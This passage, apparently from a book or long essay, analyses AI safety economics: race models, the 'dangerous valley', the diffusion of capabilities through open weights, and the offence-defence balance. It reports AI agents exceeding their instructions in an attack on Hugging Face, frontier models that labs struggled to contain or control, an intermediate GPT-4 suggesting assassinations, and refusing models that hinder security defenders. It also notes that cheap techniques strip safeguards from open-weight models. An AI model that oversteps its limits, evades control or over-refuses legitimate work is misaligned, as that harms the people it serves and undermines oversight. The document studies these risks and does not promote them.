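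The failure at United resembles the one at OpenAI, where a warning reached one team but not the people running the tests. METR wants independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reported that investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Air accident investigators have comparable access by law, while METR's researchers entered OpenAI by invitation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any further reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. But the company concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

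Airlines also had advantages that AI companies lack. Nobody can overlook a plane crash, whereas two of the companies that Claude reached did not know it had reached them. A regulator can ground every aircraft of a faulty type. And the industry could learn from each crash because no single crash could destroy it.

Even aviation has been better at preventing accidents than deliberate harm. After hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon in 2001, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors to keep attackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain, then flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

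## Whether safety costs enough for builders to skip it

Programmers kept using C and C++ partly because Java's protection against memory errors made programs slower, and partly because rewriting old code is expensive. AGI developers could likewise resist a safe design if it made their systems much slower or more expensive to build.

Making a system safer can lose a builder capability, time or money. Removing dangerous material from the training data can also make the model worse at something customers want. Tests and reviews can delay a release while rivals carry on. The builder may also have to spend money on safeguards, such as the computing power for a second AI to monitor the first. Hiring more engineers can sometimes shorten the testing, but a company that falls three months behind may not be able to regain its lead by spending more.

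Even builders who don't care about safety would adopt a safe design if it cost nothing extra. If a safe design worked better than the alternatives, it would spread without any law or treaty, as other engineering improvements do. People would then build unsafe systems only by mistake or out of malice.

Builders can choose a safe design even if it costs something, but the cost may have to be very low if there are many builders. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) describes situations in which skipping a precaution benefits each builder whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody skipped it. Suppose that each builder who skips the safe design causes 100 units of harm, spread evenly over all the builders. With five builders, each suffers 20 units of the harm it causes, so a selfish builder will use the safe design if it costs less than 20. If it costs 30,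 all five skip it, and each saves 30 but suffers 100. With fifty builders, each suffers only 2 units of the harm it causes, so selfish builders will use the safe design only if it costs less than 2.

Builders who deal with one another for years may have more reason to take precautions, because each can threaten to drop its own if another does. Such threats work only if the builders care enough about the future and can detect cheating, and they are useless if the first violation kills everyone.

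### What customers will pay for

Some safety work gains developers more than they spend on it, because customers want systems that can be reliably controlled. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that a system is more useful to its developer if it is more likely to do what the developer intends. An AI agent that occasionally deletes its customers' files will lose business to one that doesn't, even if the first is cleverer. The same technique often makes a system both safer and more useful. For example, developers have used training from human feedback to make models better at summarising text and more likely to refuse harmful requests.

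Customers who want a system to obey them may not want it to refuse their requests. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible before training it to avoid harm. A tester who posed as an anti-AI radical reported that the version in between suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some. OpenAI presumably never meant to release that version, but a less careful company could sell a system that obeys harmful requests, and some customers would prefer it.

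Customers also can't pay for safety they can't see. Guest and colleagues note that developers find out quickly from users and benchmarks whether a system has become more useful, but that they can hardly measure a fall in the risk of a rare catastrophe. Two models might do the same work equally well even though one would act against its owners if it got the chance. Without an outside test to tell them apart, no buyer would pay more for the safe one.

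The market will probably supply everyday reliability by itself, but it is much less likely to supply restraint or protection against disasters that have never happened.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much safety competing teams would give up in order to be first. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

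A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't mind who wins, while teams with an enmity of 1 think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. If *µ* is large, the gaps in capability between teams are usually large, so skimping seldom changes who wins.

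In an example with two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time, for an average payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If one team cuts its safety to 0.7, its chance of winning rises to about 60% and its payoff to about 0.42. The other team then has a reason to cut its safety as well.

The two teams stop cutting precautions at a level of 0.5, where each has an average payoff of 0.25. A team that moved alone to 0.4 or 0.6 would get slightly less. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. The chance of disaster at this point is 50%. If both teams had taken every precaution, each would have had an average payoff of 0.5, with no risk of disaster.

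The general formula comes from comparing the gain and loss from a tiny cut in safety, *ε*. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, which equals *es*, so the gain is *εes*/*µ*. The loss is *ε* multiplied by 1/*n*, the chance that the team would have won anyway and now has a less safe AI. Gain and loss are equal when

*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

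If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

A safe design that slows a team less has the same effect in this model as a larger *µ*. Suppose total safety slows a team only half as much, so that its score is *c* − *s*/2. Doubling every score doesn't change who wins, so the race is equivalent to one with scores of 2*c* − *s*, in which *µ* is twice as large. For the two teams above, *µ* / (*en*) would rise from 0.5 to 1. Safety would still slow them, but not enough for either to skip it, and the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to zero.

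### Rivals, enmity and information

A team's choice of safety level depends on what it knows about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1, so it takes more risk when a rival is close behind.

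The table gives the chance of disaster in several cases.

| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity reduces the risk in all three situations. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce it by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging. Merging also reduces the number of teams, which usually makes the race safer. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is large. With *µ* = 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams but only 0.5% with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to want to skimp on safety.

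Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that does know can tell when cutting corners will help it win. This is a problem for plans that rely on openness, since companies that inspect one another's safety measures may also learn how close the race is. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust teams need to agree on anything better than racing.

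The model ends as soon as one team builds an AI, so it ignores the possibility that other people will build unsafe systems after a safe team wins. It also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, and that one of them will always build, however dangerous the technology is. If builders can decide to wait, a cheaper or better safe design no longer always reduces the risk.

### The dangerous valley

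Guest and colleagues describe how making a system safer can lead to a catastrophe. A company won't release a system that is very likely to ruin the company, and releasing an extremely safe system is good for everybody. They call the range between these extremes a *dangerous valley*, where the system is safe enough for the company to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society.

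The valley exists because a company keeps much of the profit but bears little of the harm. Suppose a company would earn $20 billion from a system, and a catastrophe would cost it everything it owns, worth $100 billion. Releasing the system pays if the risk is below 20%. Suppose society would gain $200 billion from the system but lose $20 trillion in a catastrophe. Then society benefits only if the risk is below 1%. Safety research that cuts the risk from 40% to 10% would lead the company to release a system it would otherwise have withheld.

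The effect is worse with several builders. Suppose, for illustration, that only one reckless builder deploys a system when each system has a 40% risk of causing a catastrophe, but eight builders deploy one when the risk is 10%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 40% to 57%, even though each system is much safer.

The effect reverses if the research lowers each builder's risk enough. With eight builders, the total risk drops below the original 40% once each builder's risk is below about 6%. The effect also reverses if few builders were holding back. If only four deploy, each at 10%, the total is about 34%. And if all eight would have deployed at 40% anyway, lowering each builder's risk to 10% cuts the total from 98% to 57%.

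Governments could narrow the valley by requiring a licence to release risky systems. Guest and colleagues also mention a "windfall clause", under which a developer gives away profits above a very high level. If the company in the example could keep only $5 billion of its $20 billion, it would release the system only if the risk was below 5%. But a government that expects large benefits from a system may also approve it too early.

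Safety methods that only partly work can also mislead people. The Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in 2023 was so obviously misaligned that many people noticed, and it did little harm. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have fixed much of this with existing methods, but that its failure to do so may have been good for the world. Those methods might not work on more capable systems, and a well-behaved chatbot could have persuaded people that the problem was solved.

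### When safety research makes a race more dangerous

In the working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found a similar effect in a model of two competing states. In each round, a state can deploy the strongest version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or, unlike the teams in the earlier model, wait and learn more. The strongest version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Once a state has learned enough, it can deploy the technology with no risk.

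In one example, a leading state is a step ahead of a laggard and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. If the strongest version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits but the leader deploys the weaker version immediately, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy the strongest version. Below about 17%, each state immediately deploys the strongest version it has.

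If scientists cut the risk of the strongest version from 22% to 16% and the other numbers in the example stay the same, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. This happens because of *risk compensation*, the tendency of people to take more chances when an activity becomes safer. Once the risk of the strongest version is below 17%, the states are already taking as little care as they can, so any further cut makes disaster less likely. Cutting that risk to 8%, for example, lowers the chance of disaster to about 9%.

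Bitter rivals are more willing to deploy a dangerous technology anyway, so safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high. In this model, high enmity is still bad overall because it never lowers the risk and often raises it. It can also make a laggard more reckless than a state that has caught up, if the laggard's poorer technology has a decent chance of winning. If that chance is small, the laggard has little reason not to wait.

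Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold a safety result until it is good enough to reduce the risk substantially, or work on making weaker versions safer so that states will prefer them. This advice is hard to follow because nobody knows where the thresholds are for AI, and withholding a result leaves builders who would deploy anyway with a more dangerous system. The example also assumes that the states settle on the most cautious behaviour that is stable. If they are already more reckless than that, they have less caution to lose when safety improves.

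A complete theory of safe design would avoid this problem for everyone who used it correctly, because it would take them all the way across the valley. The danger comes from an incomplete theory, or one that builders trust too much.

### The dispute over training from human feedback

People disagree about whether this has already happened with training from human feedback. Nielsen thinks the technique contributed to ChatGPT's success and so sped up the race. Nielsen calls such alignment work "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to improve their products. No customer will pay for work on stopping the spread of dangerous technologies, and Nielsen argues that too few people do it. Nielsen compares alignment researchers to an aspiring Olympic swimmer who trains only by strengthening the arms, which helps at first but eventually produces a weightlifter instead.

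Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on the technique at OpenAI, defended it in a 2023 essay. He argued that researchers need to solve simple problems before they can work productively on hard ones, and that more ambitious alignment methods need much of the same machinery. He thought others would soon have developed the technique anyway, and guessed that his own work on it and on early language models had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He thought holding useful techniques back might even be dangerous, because people would underestimate what AI could do and then catch up more suddenly.

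A critic replied that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment, and attributed most of that effect to human feedback. Christiano answered that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. In his view, ChatGPT caught on because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have discovered this soon anyway.

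Christiano's argument about timing is stronger, because customers wanted polite chatbots that followed instructions and several well-funded companies could make them. But if companies will do such work for profit, donors and governments add little by paying for more of it. Guest and colleagues therefore advise them to fund alignment work, such as research on detecting deception, that most reduces large risks relative to how much more useful it makes AI systems.

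Nielsen also makes the much stronger claim, while hoping to be wrong, that alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have in many cases raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster. That would be true only if their work has done more harm by speeding up AI than good by making it safer. Neither Nielsen nor Christiano has measured both effects.

### What builders gave up in 2026

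In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot gave up some capability in its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for the sake of safety. It had found that the model became better at hacking as training went on. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

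Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. A version that Moonshot had trained without removing anything solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

Cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills seems to have done little harm to its programming ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the released model scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The model might have scored higher without the cut, so we can't tell from this score how much ability it lost. But customers still got one of the best programming models available.

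The gain in safety was small too. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% of the hacking tasks, so the new model's extra training added far more hacking skill than the removal took away. Much of the remaining skill probably comes from being good at programming, and removing that ability would hurt customers far more. Moonshot aimed only to avoid pushing open-weight models beyond what closed models could already do. But its restraint achieves little when an attacker can instead choose DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% of the same tasks.

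OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back on safety grounds, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. That month, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Together with the company's pause in training in September, this is evidence that a leading builder will accept some delay while rivals keep releasing models.

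The delay is weaker evidence about whether builders would accept larger sacrifices for safety. It lasted only weeks and followed a public embarrassment, the attack on Hugging Face. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have fixed that fault in GPT-6.1 Astra for commercial reasons alone.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had struggled in internal tests to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

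A company that kept a model for internal use would lose sales, but it could still use the model to write code and do research, including research on the next model. The company would therefore appear to avoid choosing between safety and progress, and it would have much less reason to wait for a safe design than if it had to leave the model switched off. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on a model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

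## How fast the ability to build advanced AI spreads

A company that holds a model back gains only as much time as its rivals need to build something similar. The number of builders grows as three things spread. Ideas can spread in a day, because anybody can read a published paper. A trained model is a file, so it can spread almost as fast once its developer releases the weights or a thief steals them. The chips and skill needed to train a new model spread much more slowly.

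An attacker who wants help from AI may need only a copy of a model's weights and enough chips to run it. Turning a new theory into an AGI requires understanding the theory, and probably many more chips. Thousands of people might therefore be able to modify a dangerous system while only a handful of companies could train one.

### Two effects of efficiency

Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attribute such falls to cheaper chips and to methods that need less computation. They describe an *access effect*, in which more builders can reach a given level of performance as it gets cheaper. They also describe a *performance effect*, in which a given budget buys better performance, so the builders with the largest budgets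 reach new levels first.

Suppose a dangerous system would cost $2 billion to train, and three builders can spend $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000. The richest can afford it once training becomes twice as efficient, the next after a 200-fold improvement, and the poorest after a 20,000-fold improvement. By then, the richest can train a system that would have cost $20 trillion at the start.

If this model is right, dangerous abilities will appear first in a few large companies, which governments can watch closely. Everyone else then has some time to prepare, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. Pilz and colleagues add that the leaders' advantage shrinks when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer helps much. AGI may have no such ceiling, but a builder whose system is capable enough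 to cause a catastrophe is dangerous even if the leaders are far ahead, unless the leaders can stop that system.

The leaders also spend more every year. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Since 2023, a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year. If both trends continue, a builder with a constant budget could buy more computation every year, but the leaders' advantage over that builder would still grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

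### What a billion-dollar training run will cost

Suppose better methods divide the computation needed for a given ability by three each year. After five years, the ability would need 243 (3^5) times less computation, so a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million. The number of companies that could afford it would grow from a handful to thousands.

A common estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of a given capability threefold each year. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that all put the rate at about three- or fourfold. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) gives a higher best guess of about tenfold. At that rate, matching the result of a billion-dollar training run would cost only $10,000 after five years.

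Ho's 80% range is twofold to fiftyfold a year, which would put the cost after five years between $31 million and about $3. Training a leading model for $3 is implausible, so the fastest rates probably can't last that long. Some estimates are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation that any model has needed to reach each level of ability. The weighted average across levels is sixtyfold a year, while the median is sixteenfold.

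The estimates vary so much because the data are poor. Companies often don't disclose how much computation they used, and a benchmark becomes useless for comparison once most models get nearly everything right. Ho reports the criticism that his earlier work assumed all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Dropping that assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

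The next table shows how long builders with smaller budgets would have to wait before they could afford to repeat a training run that costs a billion dollars today, assuming that chip performance per dollar continues to grow 49% a year.

| Builder's budget | Wait if methods improve threefold a year | Wait if they improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |
| $100,000 | 6.2 years | 3.4 years |
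| $1,000 | 9.2 years | 5.1 years |

These costs cover only computation. A builder also has to pay staff, collect data and run experiments that fail, and must already know the improved methods.

Some of the savings are available only to followers. In *distillation*, a builder trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and needed only 3% of the computation. Catching up with a leader this way is cheap, but overtaking one is much harder, so the first AGI will probably cost far more to build than the tenth.

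### How far behind open-weight models are

People who download a model don't have to repeat its training. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long they have to wait for an open-weight model to match a closed one. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

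On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level earlier, a gap of 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

The gap is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October, reported that the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Barry used an index that combines many hacking tests. An earlier version used about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a software flaw, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities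 overhyped*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on that index when it appeared in April. A jump like that lengthens the gap until an open-weight model matches it.

The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, in which case the public results understate how far behind open models are.

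Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, a company might finish a model in January and release it in April, and an open-weight model might match it in July. The measured gap would be three months, but the company would have had the ability for six. By July it might also have a much stronger unreleased model. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic hold models far more powerful than their public ones, which suggests that the true gap is considerably larger than three months, though outsiders can't say by how much.

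The larger gap matters most for a pivotal act, because a company could use its private model to carry one out. A hospital can defend itself only with models it is allowed to use, so its head start is at most the time between public release and open release.

Dangerous abilities also eventually reach ordinary computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. At the time, a government wanting to keep a new ability off home computers had about a year to do it.

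### Safeguards on models that anyone can change

Earlier access would matter less if the safeguards stayed in place. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor customers, block suspicious requests and ban people who make them. AISI points out that the developer cannot apply any of these measures to every copy once the weights are public. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. In AISI's tests of recent open-weight models, safeguards were barely an obstacle.

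Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, also concluded that GLM-5.3 had abilities similar to Mythos Preview's within about five months of that model's limited release. Simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in such findings because it sells a competing product, but a US government centre also assessed GLM-5.3 and called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

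Safeguards last longer when a developer removes dangerous material before training. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and AISI found that a model trained without certain biological material resisted later tampering much better than models with safeguards added at the end of training. But the model could still use such material if somebody supplied it. Filtering works best for specialised knowledge, and it can't easily remove an ability that comes from a useful skill, as Moonshot found with hacking and programming.

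One way to judge a safeguard is to compare the cost of removing it with the cost of training a similar model from scratch. In the work by Esvelt and colleagues, removal cost a few hundred dollars. At that price, releasing the weights gives the unsafe version to almost anyone who wants it. Releasing them would add hardly any unsafe builders if removal cost nearly as much as training. A safe design that achieved this would be a great advance, because its safety would survive publication, but no existing safeguard comes close.

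### Who has the chips and the know-how

Training new models is still concentrated in a few places. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. One of the largest Chinese sites, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

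Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate that the buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the chips already running were equivalent to about 81,000 NVIDIA H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2's computing power is also uncertain. The 7% figure implies that it has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, while Epoch AI's dashboard lists 1.5 million, which would lower Horinger's share to about 5%.

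China can't quickly close the gap in computing power. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as NVIDIA, because export controls limit its access to manufacturing equipment. However, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for October, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers evaded export controls by moving $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

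Yet a Chinese company made the open-weight model that was only three months behind. The concentration of chips has given the leaders a short lead rather than a monopoly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and a speculative estimate in Epoch AI's data puts its training at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with GPT-5's 150, after about an eleventh of the computation.

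Know-how may protect the leading companies' advantage as much as chips do, though it is harder to measure. Ho thinks most of the recent gains in efficiency may have come from better data, and these companies spend billions of dollars on data and training tasks that they don't publish. Even developers who release their weights withhold much of the recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it and retrain it, but can't tell from the weights how to build the next one.

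### If a few simple ideas are enough

These calculations assume that AI will keep improving in roughly the same way. A theory of safe AGI might include a new understanding of intelligence, and that could greatly reduce the computation AGI needs.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't require a data centre. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 FLOP per second would probably be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software, though he thought the true figure could be much higher or lower. Twenty years at that speed comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Ten thousand H100 chips could do that much computation in less than a day, and the total is below the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban the training of new models. This estimate leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before any individual began to learn. Designers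 might have to repeat some of that work, and would still have to find the right software.

If general intelligence rests on a few simple principles, access to chips may no longer limit who can build it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments probably couldn't control AI by restricting computing power if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

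Recent history partly supports both views. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces the improvement in training methods from 2017 to 2023 to particular inventions. Two of them account for 88% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the *Transformer*, which most language models now use. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A lecturer could explain both in an afternoon, and researchers in the field have known them for years.

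But these ideas help large builders most. In small experiments with 10^15 FLOP, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an LSTM to do equally well. With thirty times as much computation, it needed 26 times less. If the trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, it would need over 20,000 times less. That is a bold extrapolation, because the largest experiment used only 10^18 FLOP. Still, the trend suggests that even a simple, public idea can help a company with a huge cluster far more than a student with one chip.

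Small builders may also fail to recognise such an idea. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that such methods can bring little benefit, or even worsen results, in small training runs, so somebody who tried one at home might reasonably give up on it.

If a breakthrough worked on a home computer, the number of possible builders would jump from a handful to millions, perhaps within weeks of publication. The largest companies would still have an advantage, because they could run hundreds of thousands of copies where a hobbyist could run one. But if each of a million builders independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%.

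### Would it help to keep the theory secret?

Whoever discovered a theory of safe design would have to decide whether to publish it. If the explanation of why a design is safe also explains how to make it intelligent, keeping the dangerous knowledge from other builders would also keep the safety knowledge from them.

Suppose publishing the theory would lead fifty builders to make an AGI, each with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe because most of them follow the theory correctly. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 22%. Suppose that under secrecy fewer builders would succeed, but each would have a 5% risk because they would be working without the theory. The total risk would then be 40% with ten builders and 14% with three, so in this example secrecy is safer only if it keeps the number of builders to four or fewer.

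Secrecy would be most useful if a few simple principles were enough to let anyone build AGI, but an employee could memorize and leak those principles. A theory that depends on huge computing clusters and elaborate data would be harder to steal in full, but scarce chips would already limit the number of builders.

Rivals can rediscover a method even if nobody leaks it. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It did not publish how it had trained them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model, R1, the following January, a lag that Raschka puts at 130 days. Once OpenAI had demonstrated that the approach worked, other companies knew what to look for. An AGI would give rivals the same kind of hint even if its owner kept the design secret.

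Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in a theory. If a few builders all relied on a flawed secret theory, they might discover the flaw only when their systems failed. Publishing an outside test without the recipe would avoid part of this problem. Regulators could use the test on any system, although careless builders might train their systems to pass it.

A more promising compromise is to share the theory in confidence with builders who already have the chips and skill to reach AGI without it. They would gain mostly safety, and people with fewer resources would gain nothing. Outside experts could also check the theory in confidence. But more builders would qualify as training became cheaper. If training methods became ten times more efficient each year, a builder with a hundredth of the leaders' present budget could qualify within two years. The people guarding the theory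 would have to decide whether to share it with each new builder.

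## Whether defenders with safe AI can contain an unsafe system

Once many people can build AGI, somebody will probably build an unsafe one, even if those guarding a theory of safe design choose wisely whom to share it with. Humanity might survive this if trustworthy systems were already common and stronger than the unsafe one. Police don't prevent every murder, but no murderer can overpower all the police. Trustworthy systems might contain an unsafe AGI in a similar way, or it might do irreparable harm before anyone could stop it.

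Whether defenders with safe AI can contain an unsafe system depends partly on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning the resources needed to defend against an attack compared with those needed to carry it out. The balance differs between kinds of attack and can shift as both sides get better AI.

### What defenders start with

Defenders would probably have far more computing power than an unsafe system. Suppose safe systems run on 99% of the world's AI chips and an unsafe one runs on the other 1%. If all the systems are equally capable, defenders can run 99 copies for every copy of the unsafe system, and use them to find weaknesses, watch networks and invent countermeasures.

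The law also favours defenders. The owners of a safe system can hire people, raise money and ask a court to disconnect a suspicious data centre. An unsafe system has to gather resources without attracting attention, which is slower. Defenders can also prepare before an unsafe system exists.

Inside a well-monitored network, an attacker has to avoid every alarm. AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones has 32 steps, and if each had an independent 5% chance of setting off an alarm, 81% of attacks would set off at least one. But a skilled attacker might know how to avoid all the alarms, and an alarm is useless if nobody acts on it, as OpenAI found before the attack on Hugging Face.

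### What attackers can ignore

An attacker needs only one opening to get into a network. If a company has 1,000 computers and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being secure, there is a 63% chance that at least one is not. A society has the same problem on a larger scale, because perfect computer security would not save it if an attacker could destroy it with a disease.

Safe systems also obey rules that their opponents ignore. A defender's AI might find an unsafe system on somebody else's computers and have to wait for a warrant before disabling it. Governments could give defensive systems more freedom in an emergency, but this would make any hidden misalignment in those systems more dangerous.

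Restrictions already hamper defenders. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, complains that increasingly restrictive models slow down security teams in the middle of an attack. Bianco writes for Cisco, which sells security products, but the complaint is plausible. A request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out, and a model that refuses both is safe in one sense but doesn't help the people it should protect.

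Rules could matter even more over several years. Suppose the attacker starts with 1% of the defenders' resources. If both sides grow at the same rate, the attacker never catches up. But it might grow faster because it ignores property rights and planning laws. If the defenders' resources double every year and the attacker's double every six months, the attacker catches up in about six and a half years. If the attacker's double every three months, it needs only a little over two years. A large initial advantage therefore gives defenders time to find a faster-growing attacker, but it doesn't protect them forever.

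### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that in some kinds of conflict, when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts, the attackers gain at first and the defenders gain later. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete wall, because an army can go round it. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going round the Maginot Line, fortifications that France had not extended along its border with Belgium, apparently in part because of the cost.

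They illustrate the effect with a border that an army can cross at ten points. To break through at a point, attackers need twice as many troops as the defenders have there, and at most one division fits at each point. If both sides have two divisions, the defenders must spread theirs across all ten points while the attackers mass theirs at two, and most of the attacking force gets through. If both sides have five divisions, the defenders can put half a division at every point, and the attackers can't break through anywhere.

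Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same idea to *zero days*, which are software flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*, each at random. Defenders have missed a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* of the flaws, so the attackers can expect to have

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

zero days. The model treats a flaw as harmless once defenders find it. If defenders repair only half of the flaws they find before an attack, the result is very different. The table shows both cases for a program with ten flaws.

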